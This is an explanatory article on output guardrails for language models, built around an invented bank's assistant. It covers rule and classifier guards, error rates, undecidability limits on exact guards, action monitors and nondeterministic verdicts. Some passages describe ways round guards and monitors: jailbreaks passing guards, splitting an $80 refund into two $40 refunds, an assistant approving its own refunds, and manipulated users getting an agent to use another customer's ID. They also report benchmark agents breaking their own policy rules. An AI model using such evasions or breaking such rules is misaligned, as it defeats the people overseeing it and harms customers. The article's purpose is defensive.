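# Deterministic and probabilistic guardrails for language-model outputs: reproducibility, miss rates and timing

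## What is a guardrail, and what makes one deterministic or probabilistic?

A guardrail, or guard, is a component that checks the output of a large language model (LLM), the type of text-generating program behind ChatGPT and most current customer-service assistants. The output may be a reply to a person or a proposed action, such as a payment or a database query. The guard is separate from the model that generated the output, and it can allow the output, block it, or send it to a person for review. Developers add guards because training and instructions make forbidden outputs rarer but don't guarantee that the model will never produce them.

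Guardrails come in two broad kinds. A rule-based guardrail uses code to check conditions that someone specified beforehand, and most documentation calls it deterministic. A classifier-based guardrail relies on a trained model's score or answer, and is usually called probabilistic, or sometimes model-based. LangChain, which makes a toolkit for building applications on LLMs, divides its guardrail documentation this way. It describes rules as fast, predictable and cheap but liable to miss "nuanced violations", and models as better at subtle cases but slower and more expensive. BeamWeaver, a much smaller project, has nearly the same comparison in its documentation.

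The split between deterministic and probabilistic guardrails describes how people build them well enough, but it is less useful for predicting how a guardrail will behave, largely because "deterministic" is used for three separate properties.

An invented bank makes the differences easier to see. Its assistant answers customers in a chat window and can issue refunds, under three policies:

- No reply may contain a card number.
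- No refund above $50 may go out without approval from a member of staff.
- No reply may give personal investment advice.

The card policy is about a pattern in the text, the refund policy is about an action, and the advice policy is about what a reply means.

### Where the guard sits

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys guards against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its safety training. It describes guards that check the user's message before the model receives it, guards that read the model's internal signals while it runs, and guards that check the finished output. This last kind is an output guard, which checks the model's text or proposed action before the user or an outside system receives it.

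*Guardrailing large language models with TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator* (Misiura, Xu and Dahlem, 2025) describes how Red Hat's open-source guardrail software handles a message. A coordinating program first passes the message to a detector for hateful and profane language. If the detector flags it, the user gets a warning and the model never receives the message. Otherwise the model writes a reply, and the coordinating program passes that to the detectors too. If the reply is flagged, the user gets a warning instead of the reply. The detectors can be trained models or simple text patterns, and Red Hat describes the pattern detectors as "drop-in replacements" for the trained ones. The rest of the system works the same way with either.

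When a guard checks a reply, its input is the text, sometimes together with the conversation that led to it. The conversation can change what the reply means. For example, "Yes, that would suit you" can be investment advice or help with choosing a card design, depending on the question it answers. When a guard checks an action, its input is a structured record with the name of the operation, such as `issue_refund`, and details such as an amount and an account.

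A guardrail's output depends on the software. NVIDIA's guardrail toolkit normally returns a stock refusal message when it blocks a request, but the developer can have it raise an error in the program instead, so that other code can handle the block.

An action monitor sits between a model and the tools it can operate. It receives each action just before a program performs it and can stop it. *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* (Help Net Security, 2026), by Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the software company Coralogix, describes his company's design, which checks every proposed action against the agent's identity, the target, the environment, the kind of data and the current authorization. A query that only reads data may pass automatically, a write may need approval, and the monitor can block a destructive action. Assaraf has an interest in the approach because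 his team builds such controls, but the mechanism is ordinary access control, so this description doesn't rely on his word alone. The bank needs an action monitor for refunds because checking the chat text would catch the sentence "I have refunded you $80" but wouldn't stop the refund itself.

### How a rule reaches a verdict

The bank's card-number guard combines a pattern with a checksum. The pattern, written in a notation called a regular expression, matches any run of 13 to 19 digits, with or without spaces. Because many order numbers and tracking codes would also match, the guard then applies the Luhn test, an arithmetic check that real card numbers are designed to pass. LangChain's built-in card detector uses the same test.

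A rule can also be an allowlist or a schema. An allowlist blocks everything not on it, for example any link that leads outside the bank's own website. A schema fixes the form of an output, for example by requiring the refund amount to be a number and the currency to be one of three codes. Some rules are very simple. The consultancy ML6 points to a guard in a published toolkit that checks whether a text takes too long to read by dividing its word count by 200.

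The bank uses a precondition for refunds, which is a statement that must be true before an action can run. The guard blocks any refund above $50 that has no approval in the approvals database. The assistant must not be able to write to the approval records, or it could approve its own refunds.

### How a trained model reaches a verdict

No one can write the investment-advice policy as a pattern of digits, so the bank uses a trained model. The bank can choose from three kinds, which differ in what the model outputs and what code must do with that output.

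A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as violating or permitted. It gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. Ordinary code then compares the score with a threshold, and the guard blocks the text if the score is at or above it. Misiura and colleagues print a configuration with a default threshold of 0.5 for the profanity detector. Some classifiers are language models retrained for this one task. Cloudflare's guardrails for customers run on one of these, the safety model Llama Guard 3 8B, according to the company's *Usage considerations*.

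An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model with no special training for the task. The developer gives it the policy and the reply, and asks whether the reply violates the policy. The judge answers in text, which the application then has to turn into a yes or no, a category or a number, as Spring (2026), the maker of a widely used Java framework, points out. Reini, in *Decisions Are All You Need*, describes the oddity of putting the question to a model that can write essays and then parsing one word out of its answer. Parsing can also fail, for example when the judge writes "This is mostly general information, although the last sentence goes further", which is sensible but gives no usable verdict. The advantages are that the judge can explain its verdict and the bank can change the policy by editing a paragraph.

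Decision models are newer. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines them as models that take a text or structured record and a set of questions, each with a fixed list of possible answers, and return a probability for every answer without writing any text. The questions and their possible answers come with the request, so a developer can add a policy by writing a new question, whereas a conventional classifier would need retraining. The model evaluates each question without access to its answers to the others. TypeSafe released the first prominent commercial example, Jev, on 15 September 2026. With a decision model, the bank would ask "Does this reply give personal investment advice?" and describe what counts as yes (it recommends a product or a move of money to this customer) and what counts as no (it explains how a product works). Spring's interface has a field for each description.

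Competitors followed within weeks. OpenAI made its Decisions API generally available on 22 October, and Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026) lists its three answer formats: a probability between 0 and 1, a choice from a list, and a score on a scale the developer defines. Price is a large part of the appeal. Abnormal's *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* explains that these models often read the text and all the questions in one pass and generate nothing, so an answer costs about as much as reading the input. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) put Jev at $0.10 per 1,000 judgments, against $2.00 for Gemini 3.8 Flash writing its answers as text. But Jev's verdicts were worse in that comparison, with a kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.38, against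 0.56 and 0.64 for the two text-writing judges.

In business software, "decision model" can also mean a set of written rules in a notation called DMN, which is unrelated to Jev apart from the label. Porcelli (2026), in *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures*, recommends these rule sets because they are deterministic.

AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes a TypeSafe customer-support demonstration in which Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code then checks eligibility and applies the refund limit. The bank can divide the work the same way. A trained model can judge whether a message asks for a refund, because that depends on the message's meaning, but ordinary code should check whether 80 is greater than 50.

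### One reply, two guards

Suppose a customer asks where her refund went and what she should do with her savings, and the assistant writes:

> Your $30 refund has gone to card 4111 1111 1111 1111. At your age, the $8,000 in your savings account would do better in our equity fund.

The card-number rule runs first. Its pattern skips "30" and "8,000", which are too short, and matches the 16-digit number. The Luhn test doubles every second digit, starting from the second-to-last and moving left, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. Here the 4 becomes 8 and seven of the 1s become 2s, which makes 22. The other eight digits add 8, for a total of 30. Because 30 is divisible by 10, the number passes as a card number and the rule blocks the reply.

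The advice classifier receives the same reply. It splits the text into short pieces, converts them into numbers, and passes those through layers of arithmetic whose settings came out of training. At the end stands a single raw number, say *z* = 1.6. A standard formula squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.6)) ≈ 0.83

The threshold is 0.5, so this guard blocks the reply too. (The 1.6 is made up, like the bank.)

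If the last digit of the card number in the reply changes to a 2, the Luhn total becomes 31 and the rule allows the reply, correctly, since no card has that number. Anyone could work this out by hand beforehand. If "would do better in" changes to "might be happier in", the score might fall to 0.6 or to 0.4, and the only way to find out is to run the model. The threshold, however, is a written rule applied to the learned score. Raising it to 0.9 would allow the original sentence about the equity fund.

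### Three meanings of "deterministic"

A vendor that calls a guard deterministic may mean that it is repeatable, so the same input always gets the same verdict. The vendor may instead mean that the guard is readable, so a person can look at its condition in advance and work out what it will block. Or the vendor may mean that it is exact, blocking every output the policy forbids and allowing every output the policy permits. Vendors tend to imply in their marketing that a repeatable guard is also exact.

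Technical writers also disagree on what "deterministic" means. ML6 pairs it with "explainable and transparent", which describe how easy a guardrail is to understand. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* uses it for a layer of fixed rules that overrules an LLM's verdict in clear-cut cases. *ProbGuard* (2026), a research paper, applies it to Llama Guard 3, a trained model that most vendors would call probabilistic. The paper calls this kind of guard deterministic because it maps a finished text to a single label, safe or unsafe, whereas *ProbGuard*'s own method estimates a probability of harm. Either term is defensible for a model like Llama Guard 3, so a buyer can learn little from the label alone.

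A guardrail can have some of these properties without having them all. If a classifier's weights, software and hardware stay the same, it can be perfectly repeatable, giving the sentence about the equity fund a score of 0.83 both today and next month. Yet nobody can read those weights and list the sentences it will block, and it will misclassify some sentences.

Or suppose the bank tries to catch investment advice with a list of forbidden phrases, including "you should invest" and "I recommend buying". This guardrail is repeatable, and a compliance officer can quickly read the whole list. But it always allows "at your age it would do better in our equity fund", which contains none of the phrases, and it always blocks "I can't tell you whether you should invest", which is exactly what the bank wants its assistant to write.

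| Guard | Repeatable | Readable in advance | Exact for the stated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund precondition in code | Yes | Yes | Yes, if every refund passes through it |
| Phrase list for investment advice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frozen classifier for investment advice | Yes, on an unchanged system | No | No |
| LLM judge on a provider's servers | Not guaranteed | The prompt is, the verdict isn't | No |

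Whether a guard can enforce a policy exactly depends at least as much on the policy as on the guard. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that exact enforcement is impossible for some policies that depend on meaning.

The word "probabilistic" can also mislead, though less so. A score of 0.83 expresses how strongly the model leans towards "violation", not the chance of getting that verdict on a given run. A frozen model leans the same way each time, but its verdict can still vary between runs. Tang and Zheng cite a study in which an identical second run changed 4 of Jev's 510 labels. Results can also change without the customer doing anything, as Cloudflare warns that it may update the model underneath its guardrails.

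### Counting the mistakes

Since most guards are not exact, buyers need to know how often they make each kind of error. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of violating outputs that the guard allows. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of permitted outputs that it blocks. Neither rate is very informative without the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that violate the policy.

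Suppose the bank's assistant writes 1,000,000 replies and 1,000 of them give personal investment advice, a base rate of 0.1%. The classifier has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Guard blocks | Guard allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating replies | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Permitted replies | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 blocked replies, about 8%, should have been blocked. The rest were proper answers to customers' questions. If the bank sent the blocked replies to its staff for review instead of blocking them, at two minutes each, staff would spend 363 hours reading, mostly on replies with nothing wrong.

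The share of blocks that are correct is called precision. With base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*, it is

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

When violations are rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, because even a small percentage of a huge number of compliant replies is a large number of false alarms. If 10% of an assistant's replies violate the policy, the same classifier's precision rises to about 91%.

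The bank can raise the threshold to cut false alarms, which lets more violations through, or lower it to do the reverse. It can also use two cut-offs, with a band for human review. PromptQL's *How Does Jev Handle Governance and Human Review?* relays TypeSafe's suggested starting point for Jev, which is to act automatically when the model's confidence is above 0.9 and to send cases below 0.5 to a person, though the customer sets the actual cut-offs.

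Rules have no score to adjust, but they still have both error rates. If the bank prints 16-digit transaction numbers in its replies, about one in ten will satisfy the Luhn test by chance, and the card-number rule will block those replies.

Researchers often report something slightly different from the miss rate. Wang and colleagues report a "pass guardrail rate", which is close to the miss rate for jailbreak attempts, and an "attack success rate", which counts an attempt only if it gets past the guard and also draws harmful content from the model. A model that refuses most attempts can make a weak guard look good on the second measure. If the model refuses 80 of 100 attempts and the guard then allows 10 of the 20 harmful replies, the attack success rate is 10%, even though the guard missed half of the harmful replies.

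Abnormal, which filters email for companies, judges whether a guard is usable by its precision, since every false alarm removes a legitimate message from somebody's inbox. It measured how many attacks each of 40 models could catch while keeping 99% of its blocks correct. Most, including every open model Abnormal ran on its own machines, caught only a small fraction. To meet that standard while catching 900 violations, the bank's classifier could wrongly block no more than 9 of the 999,000 permitted replies, about one in 111,000. Abnormal's test used 1,985 synthetic emails modelled on hard cases. A precision figure carries over to live traffic only if violations are about as common there as in the test, so a bank has to estimate its own base rate before using one.

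## Which policies can a rule enforce exactly?

An exact guard would make no mistakes, so a bank that had one wouldn't have to estimate base rates or choose thresholds. Theorem 1 of *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmed Amer, Loren Kinczel and Darrell Long, is the most general result on when such a guard can exist.

In the theorem, a policy is a set of forbidden texts, and a guard is any program that takes a prompt and a reply and always returns a verdict. The theorem assumes that the model can emit any finite text, given the right prompt and random choices. Under that assumption, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether any given text is forbidden.

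The theorem applies however the guard is built, because regular expressions, trained classifiers and LLM judges are all programs. If the policy is undecidable, even a guard that uses randomness gives the wrong verdict at least half the time on some output.

### Why the theorem holds

One direction is easy. If an algorithm decides the policy, the bank can use that algorithm as its guard.

Conversely, if a policy has an exact guard, an algorithm can decide whether any given text is forbidden. The guard needs a prompt as well as a text, so the algorithm first runs the model on one combination of prompt and random choices after another until the model produces the text. This search always ends because the model can produce any text. The algorithm then gives the prompt and the text to the guard, whose verdict is correct because the guard is exact.

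If no algorithm can decide a policy, every guard for it makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only 5,000 mistakes, or any other finite number, someone could put those texts in a table with the correct verdicts and have the guard check the table first. The guard would then be exact, which is impossible for this policy. A guard that blocks every forbidden output therefore also blocks infinitely many permitted ones, and a guard that allows every permitted output lets infinitely many violations through.

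### Policies that no algorithm can decide

Many policies are decidable, including any list of banned phrases and any regular expression, such as the one in the bank's card-number rule. Decidability becomes a problem when a policy concerns what a text would do.

Suppose the bank lets its assistant write small programs to automate account work, and a guard must read each program before it runs and block any that would issue a refund above $50 without approval. Consider an example adapted from *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026). A program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and issues an $80 refund if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It will issue the refund only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, a question mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742. Pérez-Acle tested a version of this program for up to a million steps and found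 no violations, but those tests can't rule out a violation at a later step.

Someone may settle Goldbach's conjecture one day, but no algorithm can settle every case of this sort. The argument goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker predicts that it stops, and stops otherwise. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist. A guard that could always determine whether a program would issue a forbidden refund would amount to the same checker, because adding "then refund $80" to the end of a program that issues no refunds makes it issue one exactly when the original program stops.

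Amer, Kinczel and Long's preprint also covers a policy against false statements of arithmetic, which is undecidable by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, although a policy limited to statements about addition is decidable. They prove a similar result for harmful instructions to an idealised recipient who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, but they note that this isn't a theorem about persuading people.

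The bank's difficulty is that no one knows how to write a condition that matches what a compliance officer means by "personal investment advice". The theorem doesn't prove that the bank's policy is undecidable, because it applies to a defined set of forbidden texts, and nobody has specified which texts the policy forbids.

### What the theorem leaves open

A guard can make infinitely many mistakes and still have a tiny error rate, because nearly all of the texts it gets wrong may never come up. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* shows this with a construction. Some finite list of texts accounts for more than 99.9% of what a model produces in use. A guard that allows only the permitted texts on that list never lets a violation through, and it wrongly blocks fewer than one reply in a thousand. This works for every policy, decidable or not, and for any percentage below 100. However, someone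 has to label the list correctly, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do that for every list.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a real system that limits the length of replies. If the bank caps replies at 2,000 characters, there are finitely many possible replies, so a correct table of verdicts exists, and a guard that looked up each reply in it would be exact. But the table would be far too large to build. The 26 letters and a space can fill just 100 characters in about 10^143 ways. If the underlying policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can produce the correct table for every length limit.

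Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that an agent's safety becomes decidable once its memory and running time are bounded, but that the problem is then PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for any of them. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that always correctly determines what a program does within a time limit must, for some programs, take about as long as the limit.

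Such cases were rare in Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, and the trouble came mainly from programs that someone had built to cause it. That is reassuring for ordinary traffic but much less so for a bank, which has attackers. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 comes from an attacker, one attack in ten gets a forbidden output past the guard, and each success costs the bank at least $5,000. The expected loss is then at least $0.50 per conversation (0.001 × 0.1 × $5,000), or $500,000 over a million conversations, however low the guard's average error is. The same reasoning applies to decidable policies if the guard isn't exact.

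In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), of the US standards institute NIST, extends Gödel's theorem to adversarial prompts and concludes that no set of guardrails can withstand all of them. This result is related to Theorem 1, but Theorem 1 concerns the classification of outputs and holds even if nobody attacks.

### Judging the action instead of the text

The $80 refund program defeats any guard that has to predict its behaviour from its code. An action monitor doesn't have to predict whether the program will try to issue the refund, so it needs only a simple check. The program can search through even numbers indefinitely, but if it tries to issue the refund, the monitor applies the bank's approval rule and stops the payment.

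*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* proves in a second theorem that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite sequences of actions are forbidden. When the policy is a list of harmful actions, the algorithm only has to check whether the next action is on the list. The monitor then prevents every harmful action and never stops a program whose actions are all permitted.

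The guarantee holds only if someone defines the harmful actions in terms that the monitor can check, every action passes through the monitor, and the monitor can stop each one. For the bank, the second condition probably takes the most work. If an older payment system also accepts refund requests from the assistant, and no one has connected it to the monitor, the monitor can't enforce the rule on refunds made through that system.

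The advantage disappears when the violation is in the text being sent. The bank can monitor chat replies as it does other actions, but the monitor has to evaluate the wording, which is the original problem. Code raises a similar problem. Franco and Gershenson consider a filter that inspects each program an agent wants to run and must stop any program that behaves like a known dangerous one. No such filter can stop all the dangerous programs and allow all the others. A monitor at the point where the running program contacts the payment system avoids this problem because it doesn't have to recognise dangerous programs.

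If a text can do harm only through a later action, the bank may be able to control that action instead. For example, it could require customers to complete a suitability questionnaire before buying the equity fund through its app, which code can enforce exactly. The assistant could still give bad advice, but a customer couldn't act on it in the app without completing the questionnaire.

### Rules that depend on a judgement

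Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, illustrates the limits of action monitors with an assistant that sends email and moves money. Code can check two of the assistant's three policies exactly. One caps how much money any recipient can receive in a day, and the other forbids sending anything after the user withdraws permission. To enforce the cap, the monitor keeps a running daily total for each recipient and allows a transfer only if the new total would stay within the cap.

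The third policy forbids emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list. Checking the list is easy, but deciding whether an email contains personal information takes judgement, and a model will sometimes judge wrongly.

Ray's main theorem treats such judgements as yes-or-no inputs that the monitor receives from elsewhere. Given those inputs, a monitor can exactly enforce a policy if every violation shows up at a definite point in the sequence of actions and the monitor's memory can keep track of the sequence. This guarantee doesn't cover errors in the inputs themselves. Suppose the bank waived approval for customers who report fraud, and a model decided who was reporting fraud. If the model wrongly decided that a customer was reporting fraud, the code would still waive approval.

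Irreversible actions cause a different problem. For example, a rule might require that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. The monitor has to allow or block the payment before it is clear whether a confirmation will follow. Allowing it means the money may be gone with no confirmation, while blocking it also stops agents that would have confirmed. Ray proves that a monitor that must decide before each action can't enforce this rule, whereas a system that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives can. Often the simplest fix is to require the confirmation first, as the bank's approval rule already does.

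### How much of a real policy can code enforce?

A company also needs to know how much of its own policy a rule can enforce exactly. Hong, She and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied this in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026). They call code-based checks symbolic guardrails, and one of their examples is a rule that refunds above $50 need approval.

They started with 80 published benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the security and safety of AI agents. In 49 of them, or 61%, the agent gets no security or safety instructions. In one of these, the agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport, though nobody has told it that safety comes before the user's request. Another 19, or 24%, give only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only seven have requirements specific enough to check. Five of those seven have rules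 that apply across all tasks, and all five test agents with a narrow job. The team couldn't classify the remaining five.

For the next step they chose τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents, and CAR-bench, which tests an in-car voice assistant. They added MedAgentBench, which tests a medical-records assistant. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so they used language models to write one, partly through an automated hazard analysis. They then classified each requirement by hand according to whether code could enforce it.

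| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable by code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Simple checks are enough for 88 (95%) of the 93 enforceable requirements. Most often they validate the details of a tool call, for example that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Others enforce a fixed output format, send the user a hard-coded confirmation question, or replace the model's message with a template. The other five requirements, all medical, need more complex methods that track the order of actions or the flow of information.

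The 33 requirements that code can't enforce fall into four groups. Some concern manner, such as a medical assistant's neutral tone. Some forbid the agent from making things up. Others prescribe a procedure, such as collecting a customer's details before the details of the trip. The rest need common sense. For instance, the airline agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and someone has to interpret what counts as asking.

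The 74% figure applies to agents with few tools and explicit policies. Hong and colleagues picked the first two benchmarks because their requirements could be checked, and asked for verifiable rules when they generated part of the medical policy. The figure would presumably be much lower for a general-purpose assistant with a web browser and vague instructions. They regard it as a lower bound for the policies they examined, since someone might find further checks.

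### The experiment on violations and task completion

Hong and colleagues then ran agents with and without the code checks as guardrails, using a language model to play the user. In the runs without guardrails, the checks still recorded violations but didn't block them. The agents had the full policy in their instructions in both conditions.

| Test | Model | Tasks | Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | Completed, no guardrails | Completed, with guardrails |
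|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, airline | GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, airline | GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench | GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench | GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench, manipulative users | GPT-5 | 50 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With guardrails on, violations necessarily fell to zero in every test, because the same checks defined and blocked them. The rates at which agents broke rules in their own instructions without guardrails are more informative. The medical agent did worse still when it had only general-purpose web requests instead of a separate tool for each operation, breaking rules in 39% of ordinary tasks and 78% of manipulative ones. On CAR-bench's own measure of policy compliance, which relies partly on an LLM judge, compliance rose from 83% to 97% with guardrails on.

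Agents completed more tasks with guardrails than with the same tools without them. The gains were statistically significant on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench but not on τ²-Bench, which is unsurprising with 50 tasks. After reading the transcripts, Hong and colleagues suggest that blocking helps because the agent receives an error message explaining which rule it broke and can then try something permitted.

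The guardrail checks that a ticket belongs to the customer by comparing the ticket's owner with a user ID that the agent supplies. If a caller talks the agent into supplying another customer's ID, the check passes for that customer's tickets. The bank should take the customer's identity from the login session, where the model can't change it.

### Can a classifier come with a proof?

When a requirement needs a trained model, a mathematical guarantee about that model would be valuable. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) look for one inside the classifier. Just before scoring a text, the classifier converts it into a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. The last step multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the total into a score with the same formula as the bank's advice classifier. Kezins and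 colleagues collect the points for known harmful texts, draw a box around them, and check whether every point in the box scores above the threshold.

Only one of the infinitely many points in the box needs to be checked. A lower total always means a lower score, so the worst point is the corner with the lowest total. At that corner, each number is at its lower limit if its weight is positive and at its upper limit if its weight is negative.

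Suppose a toy classifier takes two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0. In the box, the first number runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and the second from −1 to 0.8. The lowest total is 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2, which gives a score of 0.55, so a guard with a threshold of 0.5 provably blocks everything in the box. If the second number could go up to 1.2, the lowest total would be −0.2 and the score 0.45, so the guard would miss some inputs in the box.

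The team trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built boxes from 10,000 examples of toxic text. Every box failed for all three classifiers, but some of the toxic examples inside the boxes scored only between 0.002 and 0.070, and a box fails if it contains any text that the classifier misses. An ordinary test on the same examples would also have revealed those misses.

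A probabilistic version of the certificate replaces the box with one or more bell-shaped distributions and calculates what share of the distribution scores above the threshold. That share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's share to 100%, but the lower threshold also flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts in the team's test set.

Even a box that passed would leave a lot uncovered. It would apply only to the kinds of harm in the examples behind it, so a box built from toxic language wouldn't help the bank with investment advice. The proof covers only the classifier's last step, not the much larger part that turns text into points, so a new harmful text can land outside the box. With Llama, a single box contained only 23% of the harmful texts the team held back for testing. When a box fails, nobody can turn the failing point back into a sentence,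 so developers don't learn which wording got through.

Ray tests a statistical guarantee instead. The developer sets the threshold on a sample of known violations so that the expected miss rate stays below a target. The guarantee depends on real violations resembling the sample, and attackers will try to make theirs different. The method can also produce a guard that blocks everything. This happened for all 23 judges in Ray's test when the target was 5%, because the sample was too small. The standard calculation needs at least 19 violations to certify 5%, and Ray had 35 to split between calibration and testing, so even a perfect judge would have failed. With a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B got a usable threshold but blocked 78% of the permitted items.

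### The written condition and its purpose

The main objection to rules is that a rule can enforce its written condition exactly and still not achieve what the bank wanted. This matters much more for some of the bank's three policies than for others.

The card-number rule blocks 4111 1111 1111 1111 but allows 4111-1111-1111-1111, because whoever wrote it didn't anticipate hyphens. It also allows a number written in words or split across two replies. The bank can extend the rule to cover each of these cases, and code can still check the result, but there will always be another way to convey sixteen digits. It may be better to keep full card numbers out of the data the assistant receives, which would leave only the numbers that customers type in themselves. Restricting what reaches the model is one of the techniques Hong and colleagues list.

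The refund rule matches its purpose more closely, because the bank can make every refund pass through one checkpoint. But the assistant could pay an $80 refund as two refunds of $40, neither of which needs approval. A running total per customer, like the one in Ray's example, prevents this within the period it covers. If the assistant can also waive fees or grant credit, those actions need limits too. The code can't check whether an employee reviewed a refund before approving it, so an employee who approves 200 an hour without reading them satisfies the condition every time. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* explicitly rejects the idea that a token human approval amounts to responsible oversight.

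The gap is wide for investment advice. The list of forbidden phrases misses most advice. The bank could instead block every reply that names one of its funds, a condition that code can check perfectly. That would stop many recommendations, but also the answers to "What does the equity fund charge?" and "Could I lose money in it?" The bank should want its customers to have the second answer. Amer, Kinczel and Long make the general point that extra blocking isn't automatically the safe choice, because the blocked outputs may include a warning that somebody needed.

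Hong and colleagues show the same trade-off with the airline's compensation rule. Code could enforce the rule by letting the agent offer compensation only after the customer types the exact word "compensation". But a customer who writes "I want something back for this delay" would then get nothing, despite having clearly asked for compensation.

The bank may not need a correct rule for every reply. Pérez-Acle suggests that a gatekeeper for programs should aim for a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none it must refuse. Other programs can be on the list or off it. For advice, the bank could write approved answers about fees and risks, have code allow replies that match one word for word, and leave other replies on the subject to a classifier or a person.

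A classifier has a similar problem, because the people who labelled its training examples followed a written guide. If the guide covers only direct recommendations, the classifier may well learn to allow "at your age, it would do better in our equity fund". A classifier is still more likely than a phrase list to catch wordings that no one anticipated. But gaps in a rule are easier to find, because a compliance officer could read the rule and notice the missing hyphen before a card number gets out.

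## Does the same output get the same verdict twice?

The card-number rule with the missing hyphen makes the same mistake every time, so a developer can reproduce the error, add the hyphen to the rule and confirm that it now blocks the reply. The advice classifier may wrongly allow a reply and then block it when the developer resubmits it, even though nothing has been fixed.

The flip rate is the share of unchanged inputs that get a different verdict when submitted again. An input is unchanged only if everything the guard reads stays the same. Besides the reply, that can include the customer's question, the policy wording and any documents the assistant looked up.

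### Why a model's verdict changes

An LLM judge writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a judge gives "allow" a 60% chance and "block" 40%, two runs will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

Some services let developers turn this randomness off by setting a parameter called the temperature to 0, so that the software always picks the most likely token. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent identical requests to 14 commercial deployments, each one model reached through one company's service. Eight rejected a temperature of 0. Four more, all Google's, accept it but, according to Google's documentation, ignore it. The remaining two both ran Claude Haiku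 4.5, and one of them still gave different answers when 4 of 70 requests were repeated.

Trained classifiers and decision models make no random choice, yet their scores can vary too, because of how computers add. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

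A language model does billions of additions to process one reply. The graphics chip splits each long sum into parts, computes them at the same time and combines the results. Servers group requests from different customers into batches, and the batch size affects how the chip splits the sums. The bank's reply may therefore get a slightly different score at noon, when the server is busy, than at three in the morning.

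A common explanation used to be that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that a typical model run contains almost no operations where that order matters, and that the main cause is server load, which changes the batch size. Willison (2025), who quotes the lab's post on his blog, found the argument convincing. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) adds that the contents of the other requests don't affect the sums. Another customer's message therefore can't push the bank's score in a particular direction.

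Differences this small change a judge's text only when two tokens are nearly tied. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through the model Llama 3.1 8B, first one at a time and then under ordinary load, with 512 tokens of output each. Typically the first few hundred tokens were identical, but after the first difference the two texts soon had little in common, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Suzuki found that answers changed on more requests with reasoning at its lowest setting in seven of the eight deployments where it could be reduced, even though longer reasoning leaves more room for texts to diverge in this way.

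Whether a small change in score changes the verdict depends on how close the score is to the threshold. Suppose the advice classifier's scores vary by 0.02 up or down and the threshold is 0.5. A reply that scores around 0.83 gets blocked every time, while one that scores around 0.51 gets blocked on some runs and allowed on others. Thresholds can keep most score changes from affecting the outcome. When Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated requests to Jev in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, its severity score changed 75% of the time, but the resulting action changed only 1% of the time.

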